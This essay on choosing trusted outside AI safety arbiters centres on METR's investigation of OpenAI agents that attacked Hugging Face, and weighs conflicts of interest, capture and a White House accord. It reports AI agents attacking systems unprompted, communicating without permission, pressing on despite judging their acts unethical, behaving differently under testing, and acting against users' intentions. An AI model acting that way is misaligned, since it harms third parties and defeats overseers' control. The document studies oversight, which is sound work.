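# Choosing Safety Arbiters That AI Developers and Their Critics Will Both Trust

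## What safety arbiters do and who has to trust them

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, decide largely for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders do some of the checking by testing models, investigating accidents and comparing a company's practice with its promises, mostly with the company's permission. Safety testing, for example, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A safety arbiter is an outsider of this kind whose judgement people are meant to accept even though they disagree about the developer.

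In September 2026 the industry went looking for such people and could not agree on any. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with warnings that AI might cause human extinction. A few weeks earlier the non-profit evaluator METR had reported on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive responded: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to taking in "embedded evaluators", outside staff with roughly the access of employees, and gave METR as an example of who might do it. The evaluators would get desks and badges, and could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the plan within hours, according to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*

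People agreed that somebody should check, but not on who. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. They singled out people at METR for ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. METR answered that it takes no money from frontier developers. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, welcomed the companies' new measures but said they relied on goodwill, which was not enough. The White House wanted the companies to settle the matter among themselves.

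Musk proposed in July that rival labs peer-review each other's models. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that he wanted government to step in only as a last resort. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the more detailed version he gave in September, in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers would let competitors run a shared set of safety tests on their models before release. Rivals have the skill to run these tests and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, or to go easy on one another in the expectation of the same treatment. Some people following the debate doubted that such fierce competitors would open their models to each other at all.

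A former adviser to President Trump had a simpler idea, which was to ask John Carmack, a programmer famous for his work on video games. Carmack's technical standing is beyond dispute, but he founded an AI company in 2022, and one engineer cannot inspect half a dozen developers. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that left much of the choice of arbiters to them.

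### What each kind of arbiter decides

People in the field use the names of these jobs loosely. The researcher Elliot Jones told Lawfare that some experts treat audits as a kind of evaluation, others treat evaluation as a kind of audit, and others define the two words the same way. But the jobs differ, and an invented case helps distinguish them. Suppose a new model breaks out of the closed environment where its developer was testing it.

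An investigator works backwards from the event to decide what the model did, why it could do it, and whether the company's own account is true, and the job ends once those questions are decided.

An evaluator tests whether the model would do the same thing again and how much damage it could cause. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the result as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The snapshot can mislead because some models detect that they are being tested and may behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes two related jobs that the company also gives to outsiders. Some review the methods behind the company's own tests, and subject specialists try the model on real tasks from their field.

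An auditor looks at the company more than at the model, checking whether staff followed their own containment rules and whether those rules were any good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the task as judging whether a developer's safety and security claims are accurate and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. An evaluator might be right that the escaped model is fairly harmless, and an auditor might still be right that the company was careless.

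A licensed verifier asks much the same questions as an auditor, but with a government's approval. Such a private body is usually called an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Depending on the law, its verdict may change the developer's legal position. Licensing also shifts part of the trust problem to the licensing office, because people who doubt the verifier now have to ask who runs that office.

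A member of an expert panel weighs evidence with others, often on questions that go beyond one company, such as whether escapes like this are becoming more common and whether the rules should change. The panel usually gives advice, while a trustee or director has a vote. That vote may help decide whether the release goes ahead or whether the chief executive keeps the job. Trustees and directors have more power than anyone else in the example but the weakest claim to be outsiders, since directors owe legal duties to the company they are judging.

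Real appointments mix these jobs. Amodei's embedded evaluators are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models (roughly, whether a model pursues what its developers intend). Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since a bank cannot remove its supervisor the way a company can remove an evaluator it invited, even though the two may have similar access.

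### The critics do not want the same thing

Critics of AI companies fall into at least three groups. Some think the companies are reckless. These include Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, whose launch Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described in *AISN #83*. Others think that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated or a pretext for control. A third group cares mainly about the harm AI does now. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and news organisations, which deploy models but do not build them. Someone refused a loan would therefore learn very little from even a perfect inspection of Anthropic's training process.

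The same facts can recommend an arbiter to one group and disqualify it with another, as they do for METR. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought, as she told TIME, that a neutral third party should be developing AI evaluations. To someone who fears that AI may escape human control, an evaluator who shares that fear and has worked at a developer is close to ideal. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, describes people in the same field as "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and as successors to those who once policed disinformation on social media.

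Gyges also thinks METR is unfit for the role, but for a different reason. Gyges objects that METR is too weak because it has too few staff, too many friends at Anthropic, and no power to insist, while Foundation for Freedom Online objects that groups like METR are gaining too much power over a technology nobody elected them to oversee. Giving METR a legal right of entry would partly address Gyges's objection but make the Foundation's worse. A developer therefore cannot assume that one remedy will satisfy both critics, even though both say METR is not independent.

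Agreement across the groups is easier to find on conditions than on names. On 18 September more than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who warn of AI takeover, but also Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of such forecasts, and Joy Buolamwini, whose work concerns bias in systems already in use. They asked that evaluators

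- belong to no frontier developer, do no other significant business with one, and take no payment that depends on their findings;
- work alongside other evaluators with different expertise, and say openly where they disagree;
- publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to time-limited redaction for a few stated reasons;
- have protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report;
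- get the access of a highly privileged employee.

The letter is weaker evidence of consensus because a forum of twelve research organisations issued it, and several of them would be natural candidates for the work.

### Independence, capture and legitimacy

Accountants' ethical codes distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An arbiter is independent in fact if the party under review does not influence its judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such influence. Nobody can observe independence in fact directly, so rules have to address appearances, such as who employs whom, who owns shares and who used to share an office.

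METR has its own version of the outsider test, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). It tells its staff to imagine publishing every potential conflict of interest in full and to ask whether a reasonable person unconnected with METR would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman, a researcher who regards claims of AI-caused extinction as "crank", thinks much of the evaluation field would fail this test.

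Written rules can also miss the conflicts of interest they are meant to catch. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for its members' work, includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer on the form was "No", which was accurate. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about ties over the previous 48 months. American heart associations go further when they write medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the debate but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Under that rule, no reviewer in Musk's scheme could vote.

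A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at a frontier developer might leave a panel of people who cannot understand the evidence. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to judging what models can do.

Independence rules exist to prevent capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described capture as a kind of ageing, in which an agency starts out as a crusader, loses the public's attention, and ends up protecting the industry it was set up to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A regulated industry has a lot at stake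 in each decision and can organise to influence it, while each member of the public loses too little to make a fight worthwhile. Stigler therefore expected industries to win the regulation they wanted routinely and without bribery.

Money is the most obvious route, and it need not go directly from developer to arbiter. Bak-Coleman traced donors who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators. Careers are another route, as with the job talks. Access is a third, and it matters more in AI than in most industries because an evaluator has nothing to evaluate if the developer withdraws its invitation. The last route, social influence, is the hardest to regulate. James Kwak, a legal scholar, argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. METR has disclosed,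 in a passage Gyges quoted, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

All of this is evidence that evaluators could be captured. Proving that they were would take something more, such as a finding that an evaluator softened or a question it avoided. Outsiders can rarely see either, so critics point to ties instead. Public bodies have a related problem, though the pressure comes from a different source. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's AI evaluation centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

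Legitimacy is separate from both. A body has it when people accept its right to decide, even when a decision goes against them. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished legitimacy that comes from people taking part in a decision from legitimacy that comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the process in between, including its openness and accountability (*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, 2013). Some evidence suggests that procedure matters a lot. Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about their dealings with police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and found that their view of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they had won.

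Results are an especially poor basis for trust in a safety arbiter. If its work goes well, no harm occurs, and a sceptic can always say that none would have occurred anyway. At least in the early years, trust has to rest mostly on participation and procedure, and in September 2026 the field had little of either. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* records the complaint that the field lacked clear frameworks for telling which evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas.

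### Neutral or acceptable

An arbiter is neutral if they have no stake in the outcome and no prior commitment to either side, and acceptable if the parties are willing to live with their decision. The two often go together, but either can exist alone. A retired judge who has never thought about AI may be perfectly neutral, yet the companies may expect the judge to blunder, and the campaigners may expect the companies to outmaneuver the judge. A panel to which each side has sent one known partisan is hardly neutral, but both sides may accept it because neither can be outvoted in secret.

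AI evaluation was fairly widely accepted at first, but evaluators may have misunderstood why. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht observed that evaluations have "the air of scientific neutrality" and are in principle acceptable to every political camp, as long as complying with them imposes little burden. That low burden probably explains much of the early acceptance. Once evaluators stood to gain a place inside the companies and influence over the pace of development, people who had never objected to their science began to question who they were.

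It also matters whose acceptance counts. Peer review among developers might one day suit all of them, but their critics would have no part in choosing the reviewers and no obvious reason to believe them.

### Six questions about any arrangement

Any arrangement for choosing an arbiter has to cover the terms of engagement as well as the people, because well-chosen people can still work under poor terms. These terms are the agreed scope, time, access, payment, redaction and publication rights of a review. OpenAI named four outside assessors in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) approved of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

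1. Who nominates? Whoever draws up the list has made most of the choice before anyone else sees it.
2. Who can refuse a nominee, how often, and must they give a reason? An unlimited veto lets one party wait for a friend or block the review altogether.
3. Who pays, and can the payer stop paying after a bad report?
4. Who sets the scope and the access? In September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. An honest assessor can answer only the questions that fall inside such a list.
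5. Who publishes, and who can delay or black out what? OpenAI's principles include time for the company to fix problems before publication, which may protect the public from a dangerous flaw or the company from an embarrassing week.
6. Who can remove the arbiter, and on what grounds?

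## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Three outside investigators later spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. The dispute over METR that autumn was partly about whether to believe the investigators.

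In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing incidents of this kind, but pointed out that people outside those companies had "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

### How OpenAI found its investigators

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. In an update eight days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, would assess the models' behavior and publish their terms along with their findings. The security company CrowdStrike was already checking what the models had done inside the two companies' networks. OpenAI did not explain why it picked METR and Redwood, and it did not mention other candidates or any role for Hugging Face in the choice. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026),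 OpenAI simply asked the two groups to do the assessment.

METR was an obvious candidate to investigate. Soon after the disclosure, it published a proposal for independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder summarised the proposal in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI had also trusted METR with confidential information before. Earlier in the year, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, the two METR staff who took the job, had led a study of internal AI models at four developers, including OpenAI.

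METR's handling of secrets is probably part of its appeal to developers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few staff may see. The policy covers access to unreleased models, but also METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies, the two things METR's critics most want to know about.

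The third investigator was Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. The summary on METR's website calls him a Redwood contractor, while a copy of the report that circulated in August describes him as a Redwood employee working under contract to METR. The difference matters a little, because two organisations' names on a report suggest that each made its own judgement. If Greenblatt was working for METR at the time, the investigation was closer to the work of a single METR team that included someone from Redwood.

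### The terms

The parties reached agreement on 29 July, and the investigators started work at OpenAI that evening. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, listed the seven questions they had permission to answer:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
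4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions closely follow METR's own proposal. OpenAI added the last one, which is fair but also the most likely to shift some of the blame onto the people who designed the test. The investigators answered that the test did contribute, because many of its tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way.

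OpenAI set the dates as well, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence it supplied came from the last week of that period. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed from the start that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides looked for wording to mark the gap. A statement at the top of the report says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

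Some of the noted redactions were substantial. The private version of the report quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty to be published, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved.

OpenAI read several drafts of the outside report, and after three rounds of feedback the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report until both came out on 26 August. Their remit did not include checking OpenAI's claims, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that their assessment informed the company's analysis.

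### How two days became six

The original plan was for two days on site. On arrival, the investigators received about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) and some of the messages the agents had exchanged. They asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a much fuller set of messages. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

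On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to go ahead with what they had, as long as the report described the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead because assembling the rest would take too long, and invited them back to ask questions and continue the analysis.

During their second visit, Wijk and colleagues tested how complete the evidence was by picking messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for only three of fifteen messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a larger set of transcripts, using a simple search similar to one the investigators had proposed, and invited them back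 for a third visit. By the end, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July.

This reflects better on the investigators than on the arrangement. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone, since it had searched for signs of intrusion, which is a natural place to start. But an outside team that accepted the selection would have unknowingly reported on less than a third of the events. The investigators had no right to demand the rest, but they were free to publish that most of the evidence was missing. That prospect may have had some effect on OpenAI, which had promised an independent review.

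### What the investigators could not examine

According to The Decoder, METR estimated in its proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower first one could establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was the narrower kind.

| What METR's proposal asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | One of the two main models, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
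| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 30% of relevant activity at first, a little over 90% by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes would address the causes | Out of scope |
| Evidence on whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |

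They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own inquiry.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not access it either. The precaution was understandable, but it meant the investigators had records of what the model had done and could not test it in a similar situation.

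The remaining agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had already released. The investigators used the same model to analyse the evidence. They had little choice but to use AI, because they had six days and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read. They set up teams of Sol agents to read the transcripts, look for patterns and pick out passages for a person to check. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could verify.

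Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that this work cost an estimated $400,000 or so in OpenAI credits, and that the investigators warned that relying on AI could weaken their findings. Part of the problem was that the AI agents made mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

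The investigators also worried about bias. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it described a plainly deceptive act without saying that the act was deceptive. The investigators feared that this had made them too charitable about the agents' motives, or had led them to exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They noticed no instance of Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out because they were not confident that they would have noticed.

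Relying on Sol's analysis was a serious weakness, like relying on one suspect's summary of the case against another. Using a rival company's model would have meant giving it access to OpenAI's confidential records. Running openly available models on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided this, though they may have been less capable. Hugging Face had already used such models to reconstruct the attack from its side. Even a partial second analysis by an unrelated model would have given readers some idea of how much Sol's bias had affected the results.

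METR could not spend the credits on salaries, so they were not income in the usual sense, but they did give OpenAI control over the speed of the investigation. OpenAI first set a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, then raised it at the investigators' request to 180 million and later to 400 million. A less cooperative company could slow an inquiry by keeping the limit low, without refusing any request for documents.

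### The complaint that OpenAI controlled the terms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who share METR's worries about AI. In online discussions they objected to the team's size, the dates, the fixed list of questions and the lack of access to the main model. One critic argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it, cut off the free credits or invite nobody next time. The same critic thought the investigators had done a good job under the circumstances, and wanted AI companies to offer the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American air crashes. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team back in twice.

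Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised the complaint in a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September. It cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. The office added that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 more posts, and suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

OpenAI started the period on 26 June because, it said, a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day. It ended the period on 13 July, the date it gave for the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's account supports that date. The period is defensible for an inquiry into this one attack, but it excluded events that a curious investigator would have wanted to pursue. Agents had been communicating without permission since May, and after 13 July they compromised parts of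 OpenAI's own infrastructure. The inquiry's scope also excluded whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern. Curi reported that OpenAI had identified six more incidents by mid-September.

OpenAI's right to redact non-public information is harder to defend than its choice of dates. Nearly all the evidence in this case was non-public, so the right covered almost everything that could support a conclusion. The same right might be more limited in an ordinary financial audit. The redaction statement is a safeguard because it lets the investigators tell readers that something important is missing, but readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important.

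On those terms, the investigation lacked independence in appearance. Unusually, the investigators themselves provided some direct evidence about its independence in fact. Wijk and colleagues explained in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" when drafting and editing, and when agreeing on redactions, but said that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

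This is an admission that the reviewed company's likely reaction affected the report, at least in its presentation. Nobody made the authors print it, which is a fairly good reason to think they were honest. Still, a reader cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter. Almost any evaluator who works by invitation would face the pressure they described, including one with no friends in the industry and no history in effective altruism.

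The best evidence against capture is the outside report itself, which embarrassed the company that had commissioned it and included findings that a captured investigator could have left out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's own 37-page report mostly confirmed what people already knew, and complained that it contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. The 91-page outside report astonished him. It described roughly 1,200 agents communicating with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack, and it recorded that some of them had recognised what they were doing as unethical and gone ahead.

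But most of the embarrassment concerns how OpenAI's models behaved. The investigation's terms excluded the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI's managers, such as why the safeguards failed and whether the company responded competently. So the report is good evidence that the investigators did not soften their main findings about the agents, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would have been equally hard on the people in charge.

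### The complaint about ties and money

Other critics focused more on the people than on the terms. They objected to METR's links with effective altruism, and Curi reported two more targets: one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and former official who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

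That answer addresses the simplest version of the charge. An investigator cannot go easy on a spouse's organisation before the spouse joins it, unless both of them know an offer is coming. Axios reported the appointment on 9 September, two weeks after the report came out, but nobody has published when OpenAI first approached Christiano, so a small doubt remains about whether the investigator was in fact independent. The answer does much less to resolve the appearance of a conflict. From September onwards, an outsider had good reason to object if the same person investigated OpenAI again. METR would need either a rule to keep that person off the case or a disclosure prominent enough for readers to discount the findings themselves.

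In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success. He argued that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and is by far the main funder of a network of AI safety organisations. He concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and that such organisations gain money and influence from public alarm about AI.

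Good Ventures is not on METR's published list of supporters. The list includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also includes pooled funds, without naming their original donors, and ends with "many others". Bass's claim about the payroll is wrong if taken literally, since METR says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. The weaker claim, that some of METR's money may come from people whose fortunes depend on AI companies, is harder to dismiss. METR could settle much of the question by publishing amounts and asking its pooled funds to name their donors.

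Even if Bass were right, an evaluator with a financial interest in Anthropic would have a motive to be hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. So would an evaluator who profits from alarm. The marriage to Christiano, if it had any effect, would have made the report more lenient. Critics can fairly say that these ties make the report suspect, but they have to explain which way they think it is biased. OpenAI's right to comment on drafts worried safety-minded critics, but it gives sceptics of AI risk some assurance that the agents' behaviour was not made up or inflated, since the company held the original data and had every reason to correct an exaggeration.

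Objections to a shared outlook are harder to answer than objections to other ties. An investigator who already expects AI systems to deceive and conspire may see conspiracy in ambiguous messages. Cotra's public role did not ease this suspicion. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that she would brief senators on 16 September alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, both well known for warning about catastrophe. Two weeks later, METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. Invitations from the left and right of the Senate suggest that METR's expertise had some acceptance across party lines, but they do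 not show that the senators thought METR was neutral.

People who want AI development to stop object to METR's outlook for a different reason. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators assume companies may continue until someone proves a particular system dangerous, when the companies should have to prove it safe. In the author's experience, people close to AI companies find this less obvious than the general public does. On this view, METR's familiarity with the companies has made it too patient with them.

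The usual defence of these ties is that very few people can do the work, and this is largely true. The investigators had to interpret the reasoning of unfamiliar models, design tests of missing data on the spot, and notice when an AI assistant was misleading them. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, said the main limit on its work was a shortage of excellent researchers and engineers, made worse by rapidly rising pay at AI companies.

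But the small pool of investigators cannot explain a two-day visit or a team of three, though it may explain why an investigator has former colleagues in the industry. Not every job on such a team needs the same rare skills, either. Someone from accident investigation or statistics, with no connection to AI safety, could have checked how OpenAI selected the transcripts and whether the redactions were fair. OpenAI did divide up the work when it gave the network side to CrowdStrike. Hugging Face, as the victim, also had its own records and no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. Its separate analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

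Moves from developers to evaluators should be treated separately from moves the other way, because the risks differ. Someone who leaves Anthropic for METR may keep old loyalties, and possibly shares. Banning shareholdings and keeping the person off the former employer's cases for a period would deal with most of that. Someone at METR who hopes to work at Anthropic is a bigger problem, since the hope may influence years of work before anyone else knows about it. The difference in pay probably also makes it the stronger temptation.

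### METR's terms before and after

METR had worked under better terms a few months earlier. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' reasoning and review confidential information about how the companies controlled their agents. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed METR's researchers about the project, summarised its conclusion as being that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations.

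METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but none had editorial control. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a Secure AI Now newsletter that campaigns for regulation, recommended the arrangement to Congress as a model for a legal requirement.

On paper this differs only slightly from the Hugging Face terms, since in both cases the company decided which of its secrets to release. The practical difference was probably larger, because none of the four companies in the study could shape the whole report, and one that disclosed much less than the others would have risked looking bad. The subject was also less dangerous for them. A general survey of risks does not identify a victim, whereas in August OpenAI was opening its records on an attack that had already led Hugging Face to contact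 the FBI. Companies are likely to offer their narrowest terms after a serious accident, even though that is when outsiders most need access.

The next published example was weaker still. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's account of its own risks, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback without altering any conclusion. Even so, a veto makes a published review less informative, because readers cannot know whether the company blocked others. The reviewers noted that they had taken on the work before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future. On 16 November OpenAI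 also signed an agreement with METR, as one of its four outside assessors.

METR's rules on money appear to have become stricter. In her earlier post, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, so long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding, and she gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. METR now says that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. As worded, the ban does not cover gifts from people who have invested in AI companies, and METR still accepts the companies' free credits. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment for their work, as they do in more established industries.

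## Auditors hired by the companies under the White House accord

METR investigated OpenAI by invitation and without pay. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that an outside auditor or evaluator would check their safety controls. This time each company will choose the auditor and presumably pay for it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, including a page of signatures. (On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to set up four layers of control:

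1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and after release. The risks named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, along with models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
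4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. The layers ought to catch the kind of problem the *New York Times* reported that day. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, but an auditor under the accord could do so if its contract with the company allows it.

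The accord creates no legal duties, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies that break public promises to their customers. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and the text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

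### The deadlines and the task force

The accord contained no dates. Those came from a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which had formally adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its early work dealt with incidents rather than auditors. A State Department spokesman said its first "action" followed an episode in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force also told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

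On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place, and the White House published a timetable. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

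Oddly, each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will presumably check. The board committee need not meet until after the hiring either. In American listed companies, a committee of independent directors must by law choose the financial auditor, because managers should not pick the people who examine them. A developer's board could copy this by forming its committee early and letting it choose. None of the published commitments requires that, and Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31, receive its first report in 2028 and still keep its promise.

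The December statement also describes the auditor's job differently. Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. In the statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The difference may just be loose drafting, but an auditor that does the monitoring itself takes over part of the first layer and may end up reviewing its own work.

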